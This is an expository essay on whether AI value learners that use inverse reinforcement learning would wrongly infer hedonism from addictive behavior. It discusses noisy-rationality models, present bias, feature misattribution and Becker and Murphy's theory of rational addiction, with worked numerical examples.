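# Whether addiction and pleasure-seeking behavior would lead value learners to infer hedonism

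## What a value learner does and what inferring hedonism would mean

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from evidence such as their choices, and then acts on what it infers. Suppose one handles the household orders of a person who smokes every day but says they want to quit. It would buy another carton if it relied on the person's behavior, but might order nicotine patches instead if it relied on what they say. People also overeat, gamble and scroll through feeds for longer than they say they want to. Much of this looks like the pursuit of pleasure, so a learner that trusts behavior over statements might infer some form of hedonism, the view that pleasure is the main or only thing people want.

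*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses the example of a smoker to warn that a model may predict very well when a person will next smoke and still be wrong about what that person values. A tobacco company could still use such a model, but a value learner has to get the person's values right because it will act on their behalf.

### From behavior to a reward function

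The learner stores its answer as a reward function, a numerical estimate of how much the person values each outcome. In chess the numbers are easy to write down (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), and ordinary reinforcement learning starts from numbers like these and searches by trial and error for the behavior that produces the highest total reward. Most human aims have no such score, so inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The largest real-world application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is at Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Smoking is a much harder case than route choice because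 many smokers wish they didn't want to smoke, and few drivers feel that way about the roads they prefer.

Many other acts can serve as evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a wide range of them as choices, including picking the better of two options, pushing a robot's arm aside, switching the robot off, giving it an instruction in words, and leaving a pair of shoes lined up by the door. The learner compares each act with what the person could have done instead, so it can go wrong by misjudging the alternatives, a risk that Jeon and colleagues point out. If the smoker's alternative to a cigarette is an afternoon of withdrawal, a learner that assumes it is an ordinary afternoon will overestimate how much the smoker values smoking.

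In economics, revealed preference is the assumption that what a person chooses shows what they want. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) applies it to machine learning by setting out when some utility function could account for a set of observed actions. Taken strictly, the assumption implies that the smoker wants to smoke, so smoking cannot be a mistake.

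People make mistakes, though. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off a store shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. To choose between these explanations, a value learner needs a rationality model, which is an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions, including their mistakes.

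The usual choice is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose better options more often and err only at random. In symbols:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × V(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a. V(a) is the action's value to the person, which is the reward it brings at once plus the reward they can expect to follow from it, usually discounted for delay. The exponential function, exp, turns every value into a positive number and gives better options a more than proportional advantage. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing exp(β × V(a)) by its sum over all the available actions gives the actual probabilities. β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks what they value more. They choose at random when β is zero and come closer to always choosing the best option as it grows.

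Someone who values tea over coffee by one unit will choose tea about 73 percent of the time if β is 1 and about 95 percent of the time if β is 3. The learner runs this calculation backward. If it observes the person choosing tea nine times in ten, it can infer that β multiplied by the difference in value is about 2.2, the natural logarithm of the nine-to-one odds. From these choices alone, it can't distinguish a strong preference for tea with careless choosing from a weak preference with careful choosing. It also can't determine whether the person values either drink highly, since, as Rawat and Rust show, choice probabilities pin down only differences in value. To resolve these ambiguities, the learner needs prior assumptions about which reward functions are plausible.

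The formula's weakness here is its assumption that people depart from their preferences "only at random". Developers who train chatbots on people's judgments of their answers usually set β to a single constant. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that this treats every departure from a person's preferences as uniform noise, even when the departures are all in the same direction. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that the formula does not describe learning or exploration either, so it does not separately account for a teenager who tries a cigarette to find out what it is like. If someone smokes twenty a day for years, a learner built on this formula will tend to infer that they value smoking highly, because random errors would not produce such a consistent pattern.

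### Present bias

Economists who study failures of self-control most often explain them by present bias. A person with present bias gives extra weight to whatever is immediate, and so abandons plans made in advance when the time comes to act on them. For example, such a person chooses $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. If they can choose again on the thirtieth day, they take the $100.

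Evans and colleagues derive this reversal from hyperbolic discounting. In the simplest version, a payoff d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its face value. Today's $100 counts in full and tomorrow's $110 counts as $55, so the agent prefers the $100. When the same payoffs are 30 and 31 days away, they count as about $3.23 and $3.44, so the agent prefers the $110. This curve is much steeper than anyone's real discounting, but a gentler one with the same shape can produce the same reversal.

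Most economists now use a simpler model, which O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) adopt in *Doing It Now or Later*. In this model, a person discounts the future at a steady rate and also multiplies everything that is not immediate by a fixed factor below one. (Economists call this factor β too, but it is unrelated to the β of noisy rationality.) *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) pooled 86 studies and estimated the factor at 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. With a factor of 0.938, tomorrow's $110 in the dollar example still counts as about $103, so the average person waits and the reversal does not occur. A factor of around 0.750 would reduce the $110 to about $83 and produce the reversal.

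O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, explain why money makes a poor test of present bias. Present bias concerns when people experience something, and a person with savings can buy lunch today whichever day a payment arrives. A cigarette fits the model far better than a bank transfer does, because its effect is immediate and its harms come years later. Apples also fit better. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) recounts a classic example from the economist Richard Thaler, in which people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year.

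People with the same present bias can behave differently depending on whether they foresee it. Someone who foresees it and plans around it is called sophisticated, and someone who doesn't foresee it is called naive. A smoker who has sincerely said every Sunday for ten years that they will quit on Monday is at least mostly naive. O'Donoghue and Rabin think most people are partly naive and partly sophisticated.

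Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with two simulated diners, Alice and Beth, who have similar tastes and initially prefer a vegetarian cafe to a donut store. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes a donut store on the way and gives in. Beth, who is sophisticated, foresees that she would give in on that route and takes a longer one. A learner that looked only at what each of them ate would miss how similar their preferences are, and one that allowed only for random error would have to treat Alice's change of course, or Beth's detour, as noise.

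### Three conclusions a learner might draw

After observing the smoker for a year, a learner might conclude that this person values cigarettes, that people value pleasure among other things, or that pleasure is the only or main thing people want. Inferring hedonism means drawing the last conclusion, which requires much more evidence than the other two.

A value learner might describe each outcome by a few features, such as how pleasant it is, how it affects the person's health and children, and what they learn from it, and then give each feature a weight, as many inverse reinforcement learning methods do. Evidence of smoking can raise the weight on pleasure if the learner has reason to think people smoke for pleasure, although a feature called "nicotine" would fit the same behavior just as well. Smoking also trades health for pleasure, so a learner that assumes choices reflect values will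 lower the weight on health. But lighting a cigarette teaches the smoker nothing and usually has little effect on their friendships, and choices in which a feature never varies carry no information about its weight. To infer hedonism, the learner would have to find that all the other weights are close to zero, which requires evidence from choices in which people could have traded knowledge, friendship or their children's welfare for a more pleasant life.

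The weak form of motivational hedonism holds that desires for pleasure and against pain often or always have some influence on behavior. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as generally uncontroversial and of little use to philosophy. Philosophers argue over the strong form, which holds that those desires govern all behavior.

A value learner might still have some reason to jump to the strong claim, because it would make the learner's task much easier. The learner must predict how people would value things it has never observed them choose. De Font-Reaulx, for example, has never had to run from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he would like the system to predict that he does not want one there. He observes that such predictions would be fairly easy if people valued things exactly in proportion to how pleasant or painful they are, but he does not think people do. He lists burgers,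 freedom of speech, the preservation of the tiger and proving Fermat's last theorem among the things people value, and he sees no obvious common denominator.

Wrongly inferring hedonism can also do more harm than wrongly inferring that this person values cigarettes. The cigarette mistake leads the learner to buy an unneeded carton, but a learner that assumes hedonism will favor whatever feels best in decisions about the person's job, marriage and old age.

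### What people want, what is good for them, and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hedonism* separates psychological hedonism, the thesis that only pleasure and pain motivate people, from ethical hedonism, the thesis that only pleasure has value and only pain has disvalue. Ethical hedonism can take the form of a claim about welfare, that pleasure alone is good for a person. Jeremy Bentham asserted the psychological and ethical theses together, but either could be true without the other. A man might want fame above all else and yet benefit from it only so far as he enjoys it. Or people might pursue nothing but pleasure even though knowledge is also good for them.

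Behavior is evidence about what motivates people. Inferring what is good for them requires a further premise, such as that all and only the basic objects of people's motivation have value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this premise is also controversial. Designers who build a value learner simply to give people what they want in effect assume the premise. If that value learner inferred psychological hedonism, it would treat people as though hedonism about welfare were also true, without anyone having argued for that.

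Psychological hedonism has a subtler form than its critics sometimes allow, in which people can desire things other than pleasure, but those desires are not basic. A desire is basic if a person has it independently of any thought about what else its object might bring. Bishop Joseph Butler and David Hume objected in the eighteenth century that people plainly desire esteem, knowledge and the happiness of others. A hedonist can reply that people want esteem or knowledge only because they expect to enjoy having it. Whether that reply works depends on evidence about the rest of human choice, but it makes the learner's task harder. Watching someone study for years does not show whether they want knowledge for its own sake, unless the learner also finds cases where studying and enjoyment do not occur together.

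Psychological hedonism is also a stronger or weaker claim depending on what pleasure is. Some philosophers think pleasure is a way of feeling. Chris Heathwood instead analyzes taking pleasure in a state of affairs as desiring it and believing that it obtains. On his analysis, people take pleasure in something whenever they believe they have got what they wanted, so the finding that they pursue pleasure is much less informative. Inferring hedonism is a more substantial and more worrying conclusion if pleasure is a feeling.

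In economics, a utility function is only a numerical way of writing down a preference ranking, as de Font-Reaulx explains. If smoking has a higher utility than abstaining for some person, that person ranks smoking higher, whether for pleasure, for relief or to keep a friend company. O'Donoghue and Rabin likewise describe their model as "entirely agnostic" about what goes into a person's utility at each moment. The word "reward" can be misread in the same way. A learner that observes a woman getting a flu shot may record vaccination as rewarding, even though what she values is not having the flu. Similarly, a high reward for cigarettes means that the person tends to choose them, given the learner's rationality model, but not that they enjoy them.

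### Where the views divide

There are five main views on how a value learner should interpret a smoker who talks about quitting. The first is that addictive behavior shows what people want, because the smoker has weighed the harms and prefers to keep smoking, whatever he says about quitting. The second is that the behavior is an error, which a learner can correct for if it has a good enough model of present bias and similar failings. The third is that a learner cannot tell error from preference by behavior alone, because the same actions fit both a person who wants to smoke and a person who wants to quit and keeps failing. The fourth, held by some philosophers and researchers, is that what counts is the preference a person endorses after thinking it over. The fifth is that cigarettes, slot machines and social media feeds are proxies that trigger responses which once led people to something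 they did want, so pursuing the proxy is poor evidence about the want behind it.

These views disagree partly about philosophy, but they also depend on facts. If people keep using a drug after they stop enjoying it, even a learner that takes all their behavior at face value has little reason to conclude that they are seeking pleasure. If people pay to have their own access to casinos or cigarettes cut off, it is harder to dismiss their stated wish to quit as mere talk. Companies have already trained recommendation systems on the behavior of very large numbers of users, and what those systems learned to recommend is a more direct test than any thought experiment. The remaining question is how people choose when they are not driven by addiction or craving, such as when they raise children, take on hard work or risk their lives for someone else, since a learner that saw only smokers and gamblers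 would have a very unrepresentative sample of human behavior.

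## How a standard learner would read compulsive behavior

A learner that assumes noisy rationality will conclude that a regular smoker values smoking, and it will grow more confident the longer it watches. To infer hedonism, it must also conclude that people want the same thing, pleasure, from cigarettes, sweets, slot machines and social media feeds. The mistake about smoking is very hard for such a learner to avoid, but the inference to hedonism is easier to avoid because it depends heavily on how designers describe the options to the learner.

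### Fitting the smoker

Suppose a learner observes a smoker on 100 occasions when they could either have a cigarette or go without, and they have one on 90 of them. With β set to 1, the calculation is the same as for the tea drinker:

V(smoke) − V(abstain) = ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ +2.20

The positive sign means that the learner infers a preference for smoking. After 100 occasions, a 95 percent confidence interval around the estimate runs from about 1.5 to 2.9. If the person smokes on the same proportion of occasions, the interval after 10,000 runs from 2.13 to 2.26. Someone who smokes twenty cigarettes a day would reach that number in about fifteen months. If the smoker would rather abstain, the estimate is wrong, and the extra data narrows the interval without correcting it.

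Treating the smoker as a more careless chooser makes the error larger, since halving β to 0.5 doubles the estimate to 4.4. No positive β can reverse the sign, because the formula implies that people choose whatever they value more at least half the time. It therefore cannot represent someone who would rather abstain but smokes nine times in ten.

Horter and colleagues propose lowering β only in settings where cognitive biases are likely to distort people's judgment. A learner that did this would rely less on choices the smoker makes during a craving and more on choices made at other times. That helps only if the learner has seen those other choices and they favor quitting.

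Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, list the three most common assumptions about how people's preferences produce their behavior: that people always choose the best option, that they are noisily rational, and that they maximize causal entropy (roughly, that they act as randomly as their level of success permits). They consider all three misspecified for human beings, meaning that none of them allows for the way people's preferences actually produce their behavior.

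Noisy rationality is still a reasonable approximation for some tasks. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from a version of it to teach a robot arm how to carry coffee past a laptop, a task in which compulsion is unlikely to affect people's choices.

### Alice's deadline

Steinhardt and Evans tested what a misspecified model infers from a milder failure of self-control. In their example, a woman named Alice (not the diner in the earlier example) has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working takes one unit of effort, finishing brings a reward of unknown size, and finishing late is very slightly worse than finishing early. Alice puts the task off until the last day, then does it. The learner has to infer the size of the reward, which represents how much she cares about the paper.

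They gave her choices to two models. The "Optimal" model assumes that Alice is rational apart from random error, and it estimates the amount of error. A rational person would write the paper on the first day or not at all, since waiting gains her nothing. Random error can explain a day or two of delay, but it is a poor explanation for a long delay. Even if Alice had an even chance of starting each day, she would let six days pass only one time in 64. After six days, the model gave a very high probability that the paper was worth less to her than the effort of writing it.

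When she finished on the ninth day, the model's estimate of how much she cared jumped back to about where it had been before she did anything. The model now attributed the whole sequence to a very high level of random error, so it had learned almost nothing from nine days of observation.

The "Possibly Discounting" model allows for the same random error and for the possibility that Alice discounts the future hyperbolically. It never assigned a high probability to her not caring. For those who think a learner can model addiction as error, the main question is whether a similar allowance would correct the learner's inference about the smoker.

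The "Optimal" model would interpret a smoker who keeps meaning to quit the same way it interpreted Alice's first six days. The evidence from Alice's last day at least ended the model's false confidence, but quitting has no deadline, so a smoker who never manages to quit would never provide that kind of evidence.

### Why better prediction does not cure the error

Collecting more varied data and keeping the model that predicts it best corrects some mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A learner that infers that the person is following a plan could predict all 100, but small errors in its model of the plan could easily bring it below 99, so choosing the more accurate model may mean choosing the wrong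 one. The mistake shows up if a shortcut becomes available, because the learner will predict that the person continues the boring task, and the person will take the shortcut instead.

Their other example, a long-term smoker called Bob, offers no such moment. Bob would keep smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm or because he expects to relapse whatever he does. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behavior in a wide range of situations, including many that will never occur. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard algorithms would not find a person's true values even with unlimited data from randomly chosen hypothetical situations. They think people rely on their experience of addiction and their insight into what others care about to judge that Bob is addicted and does not value smoking. They doubt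 that anyone can easily write this knowledge down as a formal assumption.

The example assumes that Bob does not value smoking. Someone who thinks that choices reveal preferences could reply that a man who would turn down a perfect cure evidently wants to smoke. Steinhardt and Evans have no behavioral evidence against that reply, and by their own account there could not be any. So Bob's case is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't settle whether he values smoking, but much weaker evidence about whether he does.

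*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a less extreme case, a "smart" pantry that restocks itself based on what its owner eats. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and keeps only a few small bags in the house to limit it. Because the Doritos always disappear, the pantry gradually replaces the small bags with large ones, and then stocks more large ones. Its makers promised that it would learn what the owner prefers, but it has learned what the owner will eat. Each large bag also leads the owner to eat more, which a learner that infers preferences directly from behavior would count as further evidence that the owner wants large bags.

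Inferring people's values from their behavior is like mapping the sea floor with sonar. We can't learn anything about the sea floor from the time an echo takes to return unless we also know how sound travels in water, and collecting more echoes doesn't change that. Similarly, a value learner needs a rationality model, which describes how people's values lead to their actions, and that model has to come from psychology.

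Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes the most general version of the argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The learner only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, but Christiano thinks even this problem is wide open.

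Christiano starts from what people would want such a system for. If the aim is to do a task as well as a human expert, copying the expert is enough, and a more accurate model of the expert is always better. But people will also want AI systems to make better decisions than humans do. A system that acted on a perfectly accurate model of the smoker would buy cigarettes exactly when the smoker would. To do better, it has to identify which parts of the smoker's behavior are mistakes, and it can do that only through its model of human error. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

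Developers cannot train an error model the usual way, by optimizing for accuracy, because accuracy does not distinguish good decisions from bad ones. The table contains the smoker's answers to every question anyone could ask, including "Do you want to quit?", but those answers are more behavior, and the learner still has to decide how far to trust them. Christiano does not expect a principled shortcut either. He writes that the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimizing is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants the learner to infer.

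Christiano's claim that the problem is hard is more modest than the formal proof that behavior alone underdetermines preference. He grants that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains such as driving, where people behave almost rationally, but he doubts they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. A learner that applies these models to household shopping, which may seem similar to driving, will run into trouble when the shopping list includes cigarettes.

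### From cigarettes to pleasure

So far the learner has inferred only that people value cigarettes, Doritos and putting off their papers. It could store these as separate facts, with one weight for cigarettes and another for Doritos, without inferring anything about pleasure. It infers hedonism only if it explains all three by something they share.

What they share depends on the features that the learner weights and sums to value each option. Merker and colleagues note that a designer can write these features by hand, a neural network can learn them, or a language model can suggest them from a description of the task.

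Compulsive behavior is poor material for telling features apart. Cigarettes, sweets, slot machines and feeds have at least five things in common, as some everyday examples illustrate:

| | Pleasure | Relief | Habit | Low effort | Attention capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette | the first drag | withdrawal eases | one with every coffee | seconds to light | the pack on the table |
| Sweets | the taste | comfort after a bad day | something after dinner | no cooking | bright wrappers at the checkout |
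| Slot machine | a win | escape from worries | the same seat every Friday | one button | lights and near misses |
| Feed | a funny clip | boredom ends | a glance at every red light | a flick of the thumb | the next post loads by itself |

Suppose the learner records each feature as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and that not smoking scores 0 on all five. Then the smoker's choices determine only the sum of the five weights, which is 2.20. Pleasure could have a weight of 2.20 and the others 0, or all five could have 0.44. Pleasure could even have a weight of −1 if relief had 3.20 and the rest had 0. These combinations all predict that the person smokes on 90 percent of occasions. If sweets, slot machines and feeds have the same pattern of features, observing them will not help the learner choose between the combinations.

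The designer's list therefore determines what the learner concludes. If "pleasure" is the only one of the five on the list, it receives the full 2.20, and the learner will appear to have discovered that smokers, gamblers and compulsive phone users all seek pleasure. If the designer had listed only "relief", the fit would have been equally good, and the learner would have concluded that they all seek relief. Habit is especially easy to leave out because it isn't something people want. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of the choices that language models make, includes a separate term for the tendency to repeat the previous action, because estimates of preference might otherwise absorb such tendencies. Without a term like this, a learner would infer that someone who lit a cigarette out of habit wanted it.

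Robotics researchers have observed this kind of misattribution. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) reports an experiment in which twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee and tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, but none for distance from a person. Some paths that kept the coffee away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot inferred from one of these, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop.

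Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, measured how much harm such a mistake can do. In their simulation, a robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red during training. A standard reward model judged 98 percent of new comparisons correctly when the larger cube was still red, but only 54 percent, barely better than guessing, when the researchers swapped the colors. A version that worked from images fell from 83 percent to 17 percent, so it must have been following color most of the time. Accuracy fell less on some other tasks, such as placing the larger cube, where it dropped from 100 to 83 percent. Increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task improved the baseline methods only marginally, since the larger cube was the same color as before in every added comparison.

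These experiments used cups and cubes, and nobody has run equivalent ones on smoking or gambling. The statistical problem is the same, however. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) had already examined how irrelevant features that happen to accompany the preferred option can mislead a reward model. Pleasure is a more plausible motive for smoking than redness is for picking up a cube, so the mistake would be harder for a designer to notice.

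### Which learners are exposed

Designers have several ways to keep a learner from inferring hedonism too readily. The simplest is to include choices in which the features vary separately. A nicotine patch relieves withdrawal without the taste or the ritual, so watching a smoker choose between a patch and a cigarette gives the learner information that watching the smoker have another thousand cigarettes would not. In the coffee experiment, some people's paths avoided their bodies and ignored the laptop. The robot estimated β afresh for each situation, and for one of those paths it had low confidence in every explanation available to it. A learner with a fixed β lacks that safeguard. When people in a related example pushed the arm to keep a mug upright, something the robot had no feature for, the fixed-β version wrongly changed the weight it gave to the distance to the table.

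The learner can also gather evidence by offering the person choices. Merker and colleagues' robot identifies the features its training left unresolved, discards what it had learned about them, and offers the person pairs of options that differ on exactly those features. In simulation, this beat the standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8 percent when the robot could ask only a few. For the smoker, a good question would offer a choice between pleasure and relief, which could keep the learner from crediting the wrong feature. But the robot still interprets the answers using a version of noisy rationality, so if a person picks the cigarette every time, it will infer that they value it, even if the choice is compulsive.

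Asking people for their reasons helps too. When Hwang and colleagues attached a short reason to each comparison ("the cube is larger") and used a method that ties the preference to the stated reason, accuracy after the color swap rose from 54 to 82 percent. It was still 78 percent when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. However, a computer generated those reasons and they were always correct, whereas a smoker who says "I enjoy it" may be describing relief from withdrawal.

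Learners built on language models don't need a fixed list of features. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that observes what people do on their computers for several days and proposes motives in ordinary words. It might attribute a person's administrative chores to overcommitment or to "productive procrastination", depending on what else the person has been doing. On a scale from −3 to 3, raters scored its conclusions higher than an earlier system's for depth (1.17 against −0.37) but lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). A learner of this kind can propose that someone smokes out of addiction and wishes they didn't, because language models are trained on many accounts of people in that position. This is close to the experience of addiction that Steinhardt and Evans thought was hard to formalize. The risk is that a system that looks for one theme behind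 many different habits may well settle on "seeks pleasure", which is also an ordinary phrase.

A value learner is most likely to infer hedonism if it has a short list of general features that includes pleasure but omits what usually accompanies it. The risk is greater if its data comes mostly from shopping, entertainment and phone use and it cannot ask questions. Designers may still use such a list because a general feature like pleasure lets the learner make predictions about products it has never seen.

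A lack of data can also lead learners to infer hedonism if they keep only a single best estimate of each weight. Many methods start by assuming that every weight is probably close to zero and change it only when the data supports a change. If knowledge and friendship hardly vary in the data, their weights will stay near zero while the weight on pleasure rises. The result looks exactly like hedonism, but the learner has merely never observed a choice in which knowledge or friendship was at stake. A learner that also records its uncertainty about each weight would show a wide range of possible values for friendship and a narrow one for pleasure, so a designer could tell that it had found no evidence that people are indifferent to their friends.

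## The view that addictive behavior shows what people want

If smokers do want to smoke, a learner that concludes this is correct. The economists Becker and Murphy (1988) argue in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* that even strong addictions are usually rational. In their model, a smoker knows that cigarettes are harmful and habit-forming, weighs this against the benefits of smoking, and follows the plan that is best for them over their whole life. The model also accounts for behavior that looks like a failure of self-control, including bingeing, sudden quitting and repeated failed attempts to stop.

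### How the model works

At each moment, the person's utility is u(y, c, S). Here c is how much of the addictive good they consume, y is everything else they consume, and S is a stock that sums up their past consumption of the addictive good. The stock grows with use and decays at a steady rate δ (delta):

change in S = c − δS

If δ is 0.3 per year, someone who stops smoking loses about a quarter of the stock in the first year. The person discounts future utility at a rate σ (sigma) and chooses the plan they can afford that gives the highest total discounted utility over their lifetime.

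For a harmful good, a larger stock of past consumption lowers the person's utility and may lower their earnings. A long-term smoker is therefore worse off than a new smoker after the same ten cigarettes, which is a form of tolerance. But a larger stock can also make one more cigarette worth more to the smoker.

Becker and Murphy define the full price of today's cigarette as its market price plus the money value of the harm it will do later by adding to the stock. For a beneficial good such as jogging, they subtract the value of the future benefit instead.

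In their sense, a person is potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more later. As the stock grows, another cigarette becomes worth more, but its full price also rises, because additional harm is worse for someone who has already done themselves a lot of it. The person is potentially addicted if the gain in value outweighs the rise in full price. Becker and Murphy show that this happens when

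(σ + 2δ) × α_cS > −α_SS

Here α_cS measures how much the stock raises the value of another cigarette, and α_SS, which is negative, measures how quickly the harm mounts as the stock grows. Suppose σ is 0.05, α_cS is 1 and α_SS is −0.5. If δ is 0.3, the left side is 0.65 and the right side is 0.5, so the person is potentially addicted. If δ is 0.1, the left side falls to 0.25, so the person is not potentially addicted.

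Faster decay makes addiction more likely because the harm from today's cigarette doesn't last as long, so the full price rises less as the stock grows. Discounting the future more steeply has a similar effect. With δ at 0.1, the left side would be 0.55 for a person who discounted at 35 percent a year instead of 5, and that person would be potentially addicted after all. Becker and Murphy therefore expect drug addicts and alcoholics to be more focused on the present than other people.

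### Why people quit all at once

A steady state is a level of consumption that exactly replaces what decays from the stock. If it is stable, a person who smokes a little more than usual for a while will drift back to it. If it is unstable, a slightly larger stock leads them to smoke more and more, and a slightly smaller one leads them to smoke less and less until they stop.

Instability takes stronger reinforcement than addiction does. In the model's simplest version it requires

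(σ + 2δ) × α_cS + α_SS > δ(σ + δ) × |α_cc|

where α_cc measures how quickly the value of another cigarette falls as the person smokes more at one time. In the example with δ at 0.3, the left side is 0.15. The right side is more than 0.21, because the model's assumption of diminishing returns requires |α_cc| to be above 2 here. This smoker is addicted but settles into a steady habit. If they discounted the future at 50 percent a year and α_cc were −2.1, the left side would be 0.60 and the right side about 0.50, so their smoking would either escalate or die out.

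With a slightly more general utility function, the same person can have both kinds of steady state. The unstable one acts as a threshold, with abstinence on one side and a substantial habit on the other. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why few people smoke just a little. It also explains how a temporary event can cause a permanent addiction. A soldier who used heroin under stress in Vietnam might build up enough stock to stay above the threshold after coming home, although Becker and Murphy acknowledge that most addicted veterans stopped.

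If reinforcement is even stronger, a smoker just above the threshold does best to smoke heavily, and one just below it does best to quit, so a small rise in price or a health scare can make a heavy smoker stop completely. Cutting down gradually makes little sense for this smoker, because a cigarette today is worth much less to someone who will soon have none. Quitting cold turkey is painful, but the smoker accepts a large short-term loss for an even larger long-term gain. Becker and Murphy therefore see no need to explain quitting cold turkey by weakness of will.

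### Regret and unhappiness

Many smokers say they want to quit but can't. Becker and Murphy compare them to single people who say they want to marry but can't. They think both mean that they will make the change once they find a way to raise its long-term benefits far enough above its short-term difficulty. A smoker may try a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, and fail each time because none of these reduces the pain of stopping enough. On this account, a learner that hears "I want to quit" should treat it as evidence of how hard quitting is for that person, not as evidence that they would rather abstain despite the difficulty.

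The comparison with marriage is imperfect because a single person may have nobody to marry, whereas a smoker can stop without anyone else's agreement. Becker and Murphy could reply that withdrawal is as real an obstacle as the lack of a partner. That is plausible for someone in the first week without cigarettes, but less so for someone who has repeatedly gone through withdrawal and then started smoking again.

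Other critics had objected that rational addicts ought to be happy, while real ones are often depressed. Becker and Murphy answer that people often become addicted because they are unhappy. A divorce or a death in the family can lower a person's utility while making drinking worth more to them. Becker and Murphy add that preventing such people from drinking would make them even unhappier. This answers the objection, since someone's best option can still leave them miserable. But Becker and Murphy are assuming that drinking is the best option, which is the point in dispute, and the drinking alone can't confirm it.

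### Addiction as ordinary desire

The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu reach a similar view with a different argument in *A Liberal Account of Addiction* (2010). They argue that addictive desires are simply strong appetites, of the same kind as a desire for food, and that people take drugs voluntarily and for pleasure. They are more cautious than Becker and Murphy about what addicts want overall. In their view, we do not know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying these desires, so we should presume that the addict chooses freely unless there is evidence otherwise.

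Savulescu (2010), in *The Fiction of Affliction in Addiction*, argues that addictive behavior shows what people want. He writes that heroin, sugar, gambling and the internet all act on the brain's reward system and differ only in how strongly. He also reports that addicts in a Virginia study stayed clean when offered $100, and points out that nobody can cure their own cancer for $100. A reader asked for a reference and doubted that such a small sum could end anyone's addiction for good. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong replied that the worst addictions differ in kind from ordinary recklessness, since people who go a long time without speeding don't suffer severe pain, shakes or delusions.

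Savulescu mainly argues against the idea that addiction is a disease. A value learner doesn't need to settle that question, because people can do things they don't want to do without having a disease. The payments are more relevant, because if addicts abstain for money, their drug use responds to incentives and isn't literally beyond their control. However, a person with present bias would also respond to an immediate reward for abstaining, so the payments don't show that addicts prefer to use drugs when nobody pays them to abstain.

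In one reply, *Pleasure and Addiction* accepts that it doesn't matter whether pleasure is a worthy aim. It argues that autonomy depends on whether a person's motives and values work together properly, and that dissatisfaction and repeated failures to quit are evidence that they don't. Foddy and Savulescu had pointed out that people repeatedly regret all sorts of choices, so if repeated regret showed that a choice wasn't free, a great deal of ordinary behavior wouldn't be free either.

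*Addiction and autonomy* grants that many addicts are probably willing users, but argues that their willingness may itself be a product of the addiction. Someone who has trouble managing their emotions may come to rely on a drug to do so, and over the years its relief can become central to what they value. A learner could then correctly identify what this person wants and still be serving a want that the addiction had shaped. *The Addict in Us all* agrees that addictive desires are of a kind that everyone has, but describes them as desires that can persist even when people believe their objects are worthless or harmful. If so, showing that a desire is ordinary does not show that the person thinks it is worth satisfying.

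### Do smokers look ahead?

Becker and Murphy's model predicts that if smokers learn the price will rise next year, they will smoke less now, because cigarettes today are worth less to someone who expects to smoke less later. Under a simple theory of habit, smokers ignore the future and would not react until the price changed.

Becker and Murphy's own evidence of foresight is how people responded to health warnings. Cigarette consumption per person in the United States fell by 34 percent in the eleven years after the Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964. Smoking rates among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third over about the same period, although the main harms were decades away for them. This is good evidence that many people take distant harms into account, but weaker evidence about people who were already addicted, since some of the decline came from people who never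 started.

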